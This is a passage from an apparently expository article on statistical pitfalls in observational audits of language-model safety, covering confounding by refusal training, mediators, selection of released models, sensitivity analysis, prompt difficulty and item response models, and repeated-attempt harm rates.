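The formula does not hold for logistic regression, where adding a cause of harm can change the coefficient on filtering even if that cause is equally common among filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose, in a new example, that filtering lowers the harm rate from 90% to 50% among models without refusal training and from 50% to 10% among models with it. The odds ratio is 1/9, or 0.11, in both cases. If half the filtered models and half the unfiltered models have refusal training, the average harm rate is 70% without filtering and 30% with it, so a regression that leaves out refusal training gives an odds ratio of 0.18.

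There is no confounding here, since both groups had the same amount of refusal training. The two odds ratios describe different comparisons, one between models of the same kind and one between mixtures of two kinds. A change in a logistic coefficient after adding a variable therefore doesn't show that the variable was a confounder. Comparing the average predicted harm rates from the two regressions is safer. In this example, the groups' rates differ by 40 points whether or not the regression includes refusal training.

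The choice of scale also affects whether an effect looks constant. In the 20-model audit, filtering lowers the harm rate by 2 percentage points whether or not a model had extensive refusal training, but the odds ratio for filtering is 0.85 without that training and 0.65 with it.

### Release date, developer and base model

An auditor is likely to omit or mismeasure several causes, including refusal training and calendar time. Adding release date to the regression controls only for changes that happened steadily and for every developer at once, and developers in the same year can differ a great deal.

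Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises this objection to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated how quickly better methods reduce the resources needed to train a language model. In a simplified version of Whitfill's argument, a model's error in predicting text, L, depends on the amount of training data, D, and the year, Y:

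ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

The last term, ε, is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so a regression leaves it out, and the estimate of β is biased if developers with better methods choose larger or smaller datasets. The estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is then biased too.

This bias could go in either direction. Whitfill notes that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, but that a company with better methods may need less data to stay ahead. Experiments that held methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from existing models. Taken at face value, the difference implies that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two figures could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with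 true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Leaving refusal training out of the regression can also bias the estimated effect of filtering in either direction. Filtering looks more effective than it is if the companies that filter also do more refusal training, as in the audit, and less effective than it is if companies skip filtering because they trust their refusal training.

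Adding a term for each developer controls for anything that stays the same across that developer's models, such as a long-standing policy on misuse, but not for changes between releases. Post-training effort is one of the things most likely to change, and developers rarely disclose it.

The base model can also be a confounder. If all the filtered models in an audit come from two base models, the auditor cannot separate the effect of filtering from the effects of whatever else was different about those two pretraining runs.

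### Training on data that resembles the test

The best-studied omitted cause in comparisons of language models is training on data that resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish such training from cheating, in which a model is trained on the test questions themselves. Developers may instead add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which compares pretraining documents with benchmark questions and answers.

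Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regressed accuracy on pretraining compute and on whether a model dated from after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention training on tasks similar to those in benchmarks. For the same compute, newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Because the researchers could not find out how much each model had already been trained on such tasks, they fine-tuned (trained further) all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap fell to about zero on both benchmarks.

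Two further tests support their explanation. When they fine-tuned only the older models, they created a gap similar to the original one, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. In the second test, newer models had no clear lead on two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. A lead appeared when they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, and it disappeared after they fine-tuned every model on multiple-choice questions. Practice with the format would explain this pattern more easily than memorised test questions would.

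The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks, reducing the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant. The researchers suspected that their fine-tuning data did not match these tests closely enough. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the fine-tuning examples had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining gap shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

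Later work has found similar effects but also a weakness in the method. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small math model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on a set of math problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so the adjusted comparison depends on which dataset the analyst chooses.

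Wang and Heckel propose training each model on the test questions themselves without showing it the answers. They first train the model on one solved example, then reward it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Before this step, models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter base model they were built from. Afterwards, the gap nearly vanished, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions and found that they scored almost the same on the other half.

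König and colleagues point out that fine-tuning every model before testing changes what a study measures, from how pretraining affects a model's ability to how well the model adapts to the test task.

This matters even more for harm rates. A developer could train refusals on prompts that resemble a public harm benchmark, which would lower the measured rate on that benchmark but perhaps not elsewhere. But if an auditor responded by giving every model the same refusal training, that would remove much of the difference the audit was supposed to measure. That comparison could still answer a narrower question, such as whether filtering matters for base models that will all receive the same refusal training later.

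### Confounders and mediators

An auditor who adds every available variable to the regression to avoid omitting a cause can bias the estimate. Some variables are mediators, through which a training feature produces part of its effect. Holding a mediator fixed removes that part from the estimate.

Refusal training could be a mediator in the 20-model audit, meaning that filtering affected harm rates partly by leading to more refusal training. Suppose building a filter left developers with a large collection of labelled harmful text, which they then used for additional refusal training. If nothing else differed between the groups, the full effect of filtering would be −8 points, and the −2 from the longer regression would be only the part that did not work through refusal training. If company policy instead settled both filtering and refusal training in advance, the effect of filtering would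 be −2. The four harm rates are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the developers made their decisions.

A variable can be a confounder for one causal question and a mediator for another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe training on the test task as a confounder in their paper's title, but in their causal analysis they treat it as a mediator of the effect of release date on scores. It confounds estimates of whether a new architecture improves scores, because newer models tend to have both the architecture and more of this training. But it is also part of the reason newer models score higher, so a study of that question should count it as a mediator.

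In the causal analysis, the effect of release date through test-task training was 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The remaining effect was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data cannot exclude a remaining effect of about 6 points in either direction. The analysis also assumes that fine-tuning gave every model as much task practice as it could benefit from, and that practice after pretraining works like practice during it.

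General capability causes the same difficulty in safety audits. Suppose the training feature is refusal training. Developers may give their most capable models more of it, and capability can also affect how often a model produces harm, so capability is a confounder. If the feature is instead the number of pretraining tokens, capability is a mediator, because more tokens usually make a model more capable. A regression that includes MMLU scores would then omit from its estimate whatever effect the tokens have through capability.

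If the auditor measures capability after refusal training, the score may partly reflect that training. A score from the base model, if one exists, would be a better control.

Controlling for a mediator can also create a new bias, as in the earlier example of smoking and birthweight. If data quality affects both capability and harm, models trained on fewer tokens will tend to have better data than equally capable models trained on more. The estimated effect of token count would then include some of the effect of data quality.

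### Models that developers never released

Auditors usually see only the models that developers chose to release, and this selection can correlate features that were unrelated in training. Suppose developers trained 40 models, ten of each of the four kinds in the table of harm rates. Filtering and refusal training are now unrelated, and filtering still lowers every model's rate by 2 points.

Suppose developers release only models with harm rates below 15%. They withhold the ten models with neither filtering nor extensive refusal training, which have a rate of 16%. The released unfiltered models all had extensive refusal training and average 6%. Only half of the released filtered models had that training. Their rate is 4%, and the rate for the other half is 14%, so the filtered models average 9%. Among released models, filtering therefore appears to raise the harm rate by 3 points.

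Release is a collider in this example, a variable that two others both affect. Filtering and refusal training each make release more likely, so a released model that lacks one must have had the other. If the auditor has a record of refusal training, they can compare released models that had it, among which the filtered ones average 4% and the unfiltered ones 6%. Without that record, an estimate of filtering's effect from released models alone has the wrong sign.

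König and colleagues describe a similar problem with public leaderboards. Some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. High scores are more likely to come from companies that can afford to test many versions, which makes those companies' training choices look better than they are. The same selection would affect harm rates if companies ran a benchmark on several versions and reported only the lowest rate.

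### Families with different effects

A coefficient pooled over model families is only an average of the effects within each family, even when the regression includes every confounder. Those effects can differ in sign. König and colleagues, for example, cite research in which conclusions about the best training data reversed when other training settings changed.

The average can be an odd one. Suppose there are two families of 10 models each, where filtering lowers the harm rate by 12 points in family A and raises it by 4 points in family B (invented figures again). The developer filtered five models in family A and nine in family B. A linear regression with a term for each family does not weight the two effects equally. It weights each family by its number of models times the share filtered times the share unfiltered:

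- Family A: 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5
- Family B: 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9

The coefficient is (2.5 × −12 + 0.9 × 4) / 3.4, or −7.8 points, while the simple average of the two effects is −4. The developer of family B would conclude that filtering lowers harm by almost 8 points, when in that family it raises harm by 4.

An analyst can add an interaction between filtering and family to let the effect of filtering differ across families. The estimate for family B would then depend on a single unfiltered model. With so few models, it makes sense to report the effect for each family next to the pooled figure, even if the intervals are very wide.

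### How strong an omitted cause would have to be

An auditor cannot confirm from observational data that they have found all the confounders, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett found that only four of the 64 non-experimental causal studies published in three leading political science journals in 2017 included a formal sensitivity analysis.

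A first calculation can use the omitted-variable formula. If the imbalance is 0.6, an omitted cause would need to lower the harm rate by 8/0.6, or 13.3 percentage points, to account for the whole gap. The harm rate would then be 16.7% without the cause and 3.3% with it, whether or not the developer filtered. The table shows how many percentage points of the filtering effect would remain for other combinations of imbalance and effect size.

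| Effect of the omitted cause | Imbalance 0.2 | Imbalance 0.4 | Imbalance 0.6 | Imbalance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 |
| −10 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| −15 | −5 | −2 | +1 | +4 |

A critic who says "there might be confounding" now has to say how much. Cinelli and Hazlett give an example from a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace, by an estimated 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Living in the centre of a village was one possible confounder. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live there, living in the centre would have to raise the attitude score by about 0.4 to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that a researcher could argue against such a large effect because the centres and edges of these small villages were much alike.

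The E-value does a similar calculation with ratios. It comes from a 1959 argument by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues about smoking and lung cancer. As Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) explain in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer. If some other factor were entirely responsible, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the modern formula is:

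E-value = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

In the audit, the harm rate of the unfiltered models is 14/6, or 2.33, times that of the filtered ones, which gives an E-value of about 4.1. An omitted cause could explain the whole ratio if it were associated with both filtering and harm by a factor of at least 4.1 each. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

Refusal training falls just short on both. Unfiltered models are four times as likely as filtered ones to lack extensive refusal training (80% against 20%), and lacking it multiplies the harm rate by 2.7 among unfiltered models and 3.5 among filtered ones. This agrees with the earlier result that refusal training explained most, but not all, of the gap.

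How reassuring an E-value of 4.1 is depends on the field. Xiang and colleagues cite a study of industrial pollutants and high blood pressure with an E-value of 4.25. Its researchers concluded that unmeasured confounding could not easily explain their result. In medicine, confounders with a fourfold association with both exposure and disease may be rare. But AI companies often apply several safety measures together, so a fourfold imbalance between groups of models in a measure left out of the regression is much more plausible.

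The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If the analyst counts harmless responses, which the filtered models give 94% of the time and the unfiltered ones 86%, the ratio is 1.09 and the E-value is only 1.4, even though the data and the 8-point gap have not changed. An auditor who reports an E-value should therefore also report the calculation in percentage points.

### The robustness value

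Not every omitted cause is a simple yes or no, and several may act together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that an omitted cause would explain after accounting for the recorded variables. Their version of the bias formula for the audit is:

|bias| = √( R²_h × R²_F / (1 − R²_F) ) × sd(h after removing F) / sd(F)

R²_F is the share of the variation in filtering that the omitted cause explains, and R²_h is the share of the variation in harm rates that it explains among models with the same filtering. For refusal training, these are 36% and 71%, so the first factor is 0.632. The standard deviations are 4.74 points (the earlier 5 points, recomputed with a divisor of 10 instead of 9) and 0.5. The result is again 6 points.

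The robustness value is the strength at which a cause that explains equal shares of both would reduce the estimate to zero. It needs only the t-value and degrees of freedom from an ordinary regression table:

RV = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ), where f = |t| / √df

The 8-point gap has a standard error of 2.24 points, so the absolute value of t is 3.58. With 18 degrees of freedom, f is 0.84 and the robustness value is 56%. An omitted cause that explains less than 56% of the remaining variation in both filtering and harm rates cannot remove the whole gap. One that explains 28% of both could make the gap statistically insignificant. A cause that explained all the remaining variation in harm rates would need to explain 42% of the remaining variation in filtering to remove the gap.

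*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) recommends the robustness value for researchers who have no particular confounder in mind, but this value doesn't cover every way an omitted cause can matter. For example, the strength of refusal training's association is below 56% for either the treatment or the outcome and above 56% for the other, and adjusting for refusal training removes three-quarters of the gap.

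The analyst must also use the model as the unit of analysis, because all of a model's responses share its training. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, studies cases like this, in which a whole group shares one treatment. If the auditor regressed the 20,000 separate labels on filtering, the slope would still be −8 points, but the robustness value would be only about 13%. Most of the variation in those labels is between responses from the same model, which no training feature can explain. About 2.5% of the variation left after accounting for filtering is between models. Dividing f² by this share brings the robustness value back to 56%.

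Strezhnev applied the correction to a survey study of rising sea levels, in which everyone in a county had the same exposure, and the robustness value rose from 7.4% to 12.7%. Omitting the correction makes a result look more fragile than it is. Treating responses as independent has the opposite effect, because it makes the standard error too small. Both mistakes can occur in the same analysis.

### Comparing omitted causes with recorded ones

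A robustness value is hard to judge alone, so researchers often compare it with the strength of variables they did record. This is called benchmarking, but it doesn't refer to benchmark tests. Suppose the auditor has added refusal training to the regression, and the remaining estimate of −2 points has a robustness value of 27%. Refusal training explained 36% of the variation in filtering and 71% of the variation in harm, so a second cause could be considerably weaker than refusal training and still remove the remaining estimate. For example, it could lower the harm rate by 10 points and have an imbalance of 0.2 among models with similar refusal training.

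Comparing an omitted variable with recorded ones can mislead, because the omission distorts the measured strength of the recorded variables. *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, a guide to Cinelli and Hazlett's software, gives an example with a recorded variable X and an omitted variable Z that are unrelated and equally strong. Z is strong enough to explain the whole estimated effect, but a simple comparison with the measured strength of X suggests that it isn't. Cinelli and Hazlett derive bounds that correct for this. The analyst states how strong the omitted variable could be relative to a recorded one, and the bounds give the largest bias this allows.

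For variables that differ between responses, such as prompt length, Strezhnev recommends also including each model's average of the variable in the regression, because only differences between models can confound a training feature.

Even with formal bounds, recorded variables may be a poor guide to unrecorded ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to expect the bias from recorded variables to be informative about the bias from unrecorded ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) says that earlier methods of comparison can give wrong conclusions about robustness when recorded and omitted variables are correlated. In an audit they usually would be, since release date, model size and refusal training tend to change together.

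*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) examines when such a comparison makes sense. It considers a case where the researcher observes a random subset of the relevant variables, and so can learn something about the unobserved variables from the observed ones. But AI developers do not choose at random what to disclose, and the variables they leave out, such as the extent of safety training, may well be the ones that matter most for harm.

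Benchmarking is still useful when researchers have good reason to think they recorded the main causes. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) recommends it for researchers who have strong prior knowledge of which recorded variables determine the treatment. In Darfur, the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but targeted women for sexual violence. A researcher could therefore argue that, within a village, no omitted variable would be as closely related to being harmed as gender was. This argument comes from knowledge of the attacks, not from the regression. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

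Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models, though not yet to the effect of training on harm. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) calculates how badly a model could perform on new data that also differ in ways the model cannot detect from the text, such as who wrote it. The paper uses observed data to choose a plausible strength for these hidden differences.

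An auditor estimating the effect of filtering can argue that any remaining cause is weaker than the recorded ones only if they know why some developers filtered and others did not. Internal records of those decisions, and of each model's refusal training, could support that argument. Parameter counts and release dates alone are not a good basis for it, so an auditor who has only those would do better to report the full table of possible effects or look for a comparison in which developers changed only filtering.

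## Prompt difficulty, prompt selection and repeated attempts

A model's measured harm rate depends on the prompts as well as on the model's training. In the 20-model audit, every model answered the same 1,000 prompts, so harder prompts can't explain the 8-point gap between filtered and unfiltered models. When an auditor combines results from separate tests, differences in testing could explain a gap, because the testers may have used different prompts, chosen prompts because they had worked on an earlier model, or tried each prompt a different number of times.

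### Different prompts for different models

A hard prompt, in this section, is one that readily draws harmful responses from models in general. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 2% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hard ones, and model B to 4% and 30%. One tester gives A a set in which 80% of the prompts are hard. Another gives B a set in which only 20% are. (All of these figures are invented.)

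| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | Share of hard prompts in its test | Measured harm rate | Harm rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 80% | 16.4% | 11% |
| Model B | 4% | 30% | 20% | 9.2% | 17% |

Model A is safer on both kinds of prompt, but its measured harm rate is 7.2 points higher than Model B's. On an even mix of the two, its rate would be 6 points lower. The hard test raises A's rate by 5.4 points and the easy test lowers B's by 7.8, for a total error of 13.2 points. If A's developer had filtered its pretraining data and B's had not, an auditor comparing the published rates would conclude that filtering raises harm.

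Prompt difficulty is a confounder here, because it affects the harm label and differs between the two models' prompts. It is easier to control for than a developer's undisclosed refusal training, because an auditor with access to both models can run them on the same prompts.

### Difficulty as noise

When two models answer the same n prompts, the difference between their harm rates is the average difference on individual prompts:

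D = (1/n) × Σ ( p_Ai − p_Bi )

Here p_Ai is the probability that model A responds harmfully to prompt i. Any amount that a prompt adds to both models' probabilities cancels out. The result still depends on the mix of prompts, since A's advantage is 2 points on ordinary prompts and 10 points on hard ones, but neither model looks safer because it was given easier prompts.

Difficulty still adds noise if the prompts are a sample from a wider population. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, divide the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. With n prompts, k runs per prompt, an average rate μ, and a variance σ² between the prompts' own rates, it is:

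Var = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

Running each prompt more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs of the same prompt. For example, when a harm rate of 10% is measured on 1,000 prompts with one run each, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, however the risk is spread across prompts. Ten runs per prompt reduce it to 0.30 points if every prompt has a 10% chance of producing harm. The standard error stays at 0.95 points if one prompt in ten always produces harm and the rest never do, because the extra runs add no information.

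Testing both models on the same prompts reduces this noise as well as removing the bias. Suppose an auditor estimates the 6-point gap between A and B from 1,000 evenly mixed prompts per model. With one run per prompt, the standard error is 1.55 points if the models get separate random samples and 1.47 if they share one. With enough runs per prompt to make the randomness of single responses negligible, the standard errors fall to 0.50 and 0.13 points. These standard errors describe the gap between two particular models, not the effect of a training feature.

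Similar prompts make the noise larger than these formulas predict. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped attack prompts with similar meanings and found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, the true standard error would be about 2.4 times the reported one.

The correction also changed a comparison of models. On one set of attacks, the plain averages gave success rates of 31% against the small model Mamba-2.8B and 21% against Pythia-2.8B. After the correction, the rates were 26% and 24%. When people grouped the prompts, the corrected rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order. Part of the change comes from a different estimand, since the corrected figure gives equal weight to each group of prompts instead of each prompt. An auditor should choose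 the weighting before seeing the results, based on whether the target is the average prompt or the average topic.

### Ways of adjusting for difficulty

The auditor has several ways to deal with difficulty, and they differ mainly in what the auditor has to assume.

| Method | What the analyst does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | Runs every prompt on every model | The conditions are the same for every model, and the prompts represent the intended population |
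| Standardisation | Computes each model's rate for each kind of prompt and averages the rates with common weights | Within a kind, every model got equally hard prompts, and every model answered some of each kind |
| Prompt fixed effects | Gives each prompt its own coefficient | The models share enough prompts, and the difference between models is constant on the regression's scale |
| Prompt random effects | Treats prompt difficulties as draws from one distribution | Difficulty is unrelated to which model got the prompt, and the difference between models is constant as above |
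| Item response model | Estimates the prompts' difficulties and the models' safety together | One underlying trait governs safety on every prompt, and shared prompts or models link the tests |

A crossed design needs the fewest assumptions, and it doesn't require the same prompts to be hard for each model. The even-mix column in the table for A and B is an example of standardisation. The weights need not be 50:50, and for a question about deployment an auditor might take them from real traffic. Standardisation fails if A's "hard" prompts were harder than B's, because the analyst has adjusted only for the label.

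Random effects for prompts are a poor way to correct the comparison of models A and B if A gets most of the hard prompts. Prompt difficulty is then related to the model, and the regression attributes some of it to A. Random effects suit a crossed design, where every model gets every prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses them for test items and wording variants to generalize to all the items and wordings a tester might have drawn. Messing uses fixed effects for models because evaluators usually choose models deliberately. The analysis also includes interactions, which allow an item to be harder for one model than for another.

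On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the interaction between question and model accounted for 10.5%. Averaging over several models shrinks the interaction, so the relative difficulty of questions differs between any two models more than the 10.5% suggests.

Item response models come from the testing of people, where candidates often sit different versions of an exam. The version that AI researchers use most gives the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j as:

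P(safe) = σ( a_j × (θ_m − b_j) )

The function σ converts log odds into a probability. θ_m is the model's safety, b_j is the prompt's difficulty (the level of safety at which a model responds safely half the time), and a_j is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three core assumptions. Safer models must be more likely to respond safely to every prompt, a single trait must account for the differences between models, and a model's responses to different prompts must be independent given that trait. Near-duplicate prompts violate the third assumption.

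Such a model can put A and B on one scale even if they answered different prompts, but only if the two sets share some prompts or another model answered both. Otherwise, we can't tell from the data whether a higher harm rate reflects a less safe model or a harder test. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares simple averages with an item response model when tests differ in difficulty, but its data were simulated from an item response model, which favours that method.

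### Whether models agree on which prompts are hard

If every prompt has the same discrimination, all models rank the prompts in the same order of difficulty. The same is true in the regression equation given earlier, because each prompt has one intercept, w_i, for all models. When discrimination varies, the order can change. For example, if one prompt has a = 1 and b = 0 and a second has a = 3 and b = 0.5, a model with θ = 0 responds harmfully to the first 50% of the time and to the second 82% of the time. A safer model with θ = 2 does so 12% and 1% of the time, so the first prompt is the harder one for that model.

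Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested the assumption of equal discrimination on eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 models. They rejected it on all eight, and discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. They also estimated each model's safety separately on each benchmark and checked how many underlying traits were needed to explain the results. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that the names only summarise statistical patterns and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two traits or three.

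This matters when a training feature affects one trait more than another. A single ranking of difficulty would treat a prompt about a dangerous chemical and a prompt about a popular misconception as harder and easier versions of the same test. In the earlier study of small models, the association between knowledge and harm similarly changed sign between plain requests and elaborate attacks. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that difficulty should be measured separately for each model, by running each prompt on it many times. This avoids assuming a single ranking, but it leaves no common scale for models that answered different prompts.

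Item response models are also hard to fit to AI benchmarks, which have many more prompts than models, whereas exams for people may have thousands of candidates. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of AI models into two halves and fitted each half separately. With an ordinary fit, the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated most in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions about plausible parameter values raised this to 68%.

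An auditor who estimates the effect of filtering on θ has to convert it back into a difference in harm rates on a stated set of prompts, because even a well-fitted θ is not a harm rate. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested 77 models on a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, and 67 of them responded safely more than 95% of the time. Their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with harm rates as close as 4.3% and 0.1% could be nearly five units apart. Two models with the same accuracy can also get different ability estimates if their errors fall on prompts with different discrimination (*Position*, 2025).

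### Why prompt terms change the odds ratio

Adding prompt terms to a logistic regression usually moves the odds ratio for filtering further from 1, even if every model answered every prompt. This shift comes from the same property of odds ratios that appeared with refusal training, so it does not show that difficulty was a confounder.

In the earlier example, filtering had an odds ratio of 0.39 on both kinds of prompt, lowering the harm rate from 50% to 28% on one and from 1% to 0.4% on the other. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the average harm rate is 25.5% without filtering and 14.2% with it. A regression that leaves out prompt terms then gives an odds ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.39, although the difference in average harm rates is 11.3 points with or without prompt terms.

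Prompt fixed effects can also distort the coefficient. If only one filtered and one unfiltered model answer each prompt, a standard logistic regression with a coefficient for every prompt doubles the estimated log odds ratio, even with unlimited prompts. The distortion is much smaller with 20 models. Conditional logistic regression avoids it, but uses only prompts on which the models differ. It therefore excludes prompts that every model answers safely, although they count towards the harm rate.

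### Prompts chosen for their results

Testers often want prompts that reveal failures, so they may keep the ones on which an existing model failed. A later model will then tend to look safer even if training changed nothing.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. The old model responds harmfully to 900 of them on 5% of runs and to the other 100 on half of runs. The tester runs each prompt once on the old model and keeps those that produce a harmful response, which on average are 45 from the large group and 50 from the small one. The old model's harm rate on these 95 prompts is 100% by construction. A new model with exactly the same probabilities would respond harmfully to about 27 of them, or 29%, and so would the old model if the tester ran it again. The rate falls because many of the kept prompts produced a harmful response by chance on the first run, an effect known as regression to the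 mean.

Rerunning the old model removes the part of the bias due to luck, but the prompts may also have been selected for weaknesses that only the old model has. Suppose each model always responds harmfully to 50 of the 1,000 prompts and never to the rest, but only 10 of the 50 are the same for both. Both models have a harm rate of 5% on the full set. On the old model's 50 prompts, its harm rate is 100% on every rerun, and the new model's is 20%. To compare them fairly, the tester has to go back to the full set or draw new prompts without regard to either model's results.

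Some experimental evidence indicates that this kind of selection affects model rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test questions against one language model and then ranked several models on the questions that remained. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it did not involve harm. A model built on the same pretrained model as the filter never rose in the ranking. On two of the datasets, the hardest filters also left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions could change the order. If the same holds for harmful prompts, a set collected by attacking one developer's model will make that developer's later models on the same base look worse than they should, and other developers' models look better.

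Efficient benchmarks select prompts that help separate models, because most prompts in a safety benchmark get the same response from nearly every model. An adaptive test picks each prompt according to the model's earlier responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, using about ten such prompts gave score estimates with 18% to 34% less error than using ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

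Raw failure rates on an adaptive test are not comparable between models, because each model gets different prompts. Even when every model gets the same prompts, selecting which ones to include changes the size of an effect. If an auditor dropped 500 prompts that all 20 models handled safely, the rates of 6% and 14% would become 12% and 28%, and the gap would double from 8 to 16 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deal with this by using the short test to predict each model's score on the full benchmark.

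### Prompts chosen by users and routers

Records of real use avoid artificial prompts, but the choice of model in them is not random. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task may choose a model with a reputation for complying, and a routing system may send harder requests to a larger model, as in the earlier example. The harm rate in each model's logs therefore partly reflects who used it and for what.

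*The Partial Testimony of Logs* examines which data would settle such a comparison, considering a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt and its context. Its main theorem is that the experiment and the simulator together identify how well each model would do. The log is not needed for this and can't replace the experiment. It can only reduce estimation error afterwards.

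The argument first uses the experiment to learn r*(x, m), the expected outcome when output m appears in context x. Because the experiment assigned the models, users' hidden motives can't distort this relationship. The simulator then gives the outputs that model a would produce in the same context. Averaging the expected outcomes over those outputs gives the value of the model in that context:

q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, M) ], where M is an output that the simulator draws for model a in context x

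Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value. The theorem requires five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator reproduces what each model would produce in use, and its outputs are of kinds that also occur in the experiment.
- The experiment and the log measure the same outcome, and a given output has the same effect on a given user in both and after any change of model.
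- The user's hidden state does not affect the output except through the recorded context.
- The experiment's contexts come from the population of interest.

The fourth assumption restricts the result to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, users react to what the model has written, and their hidden aims shape the later messages. The theorem therefore does not cover attacks that unfold over several messages.

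The study also compared six ways of estimating the values, in simulations and in summarisation and coding tasks. Estimates from the log alone were stable but still biased by users' choices. No method that combined the log with the experiment was best in every setting. How well these methods worked depended on the amount of experimental data and on how closely the patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest.

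If the definition of harm depends only on the prompt and the response, an auditor can replay the logged prompts on every model and judge the new responses, without a randomised experiment. The auditor needs the experiment when harm also depends on something about the user that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether a person asking about a poison intends to use it.

### How risk accumulates over attempts

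A harm rate defined by one response per prompt describes a person who asks once. An attacker can ask the same thing a hundred times and needs only one harmful answer. If p is the probability of harm on one run of a prompt, and runs are independent, the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in K runs is:

h_K = E[ 1 − (1 − p)^K ]

h_K is an average over prompts, so it depends on how p varies between prompts as well as on the mean of p. The table shows four invented models, each with a one-attempt harm rate of 1%.

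| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt draws harm on 1% of runs | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Prompts vary moderately (beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99) | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Most prompts are very safe and a few are not (beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% |
| One prompt in 100 always draws harm and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

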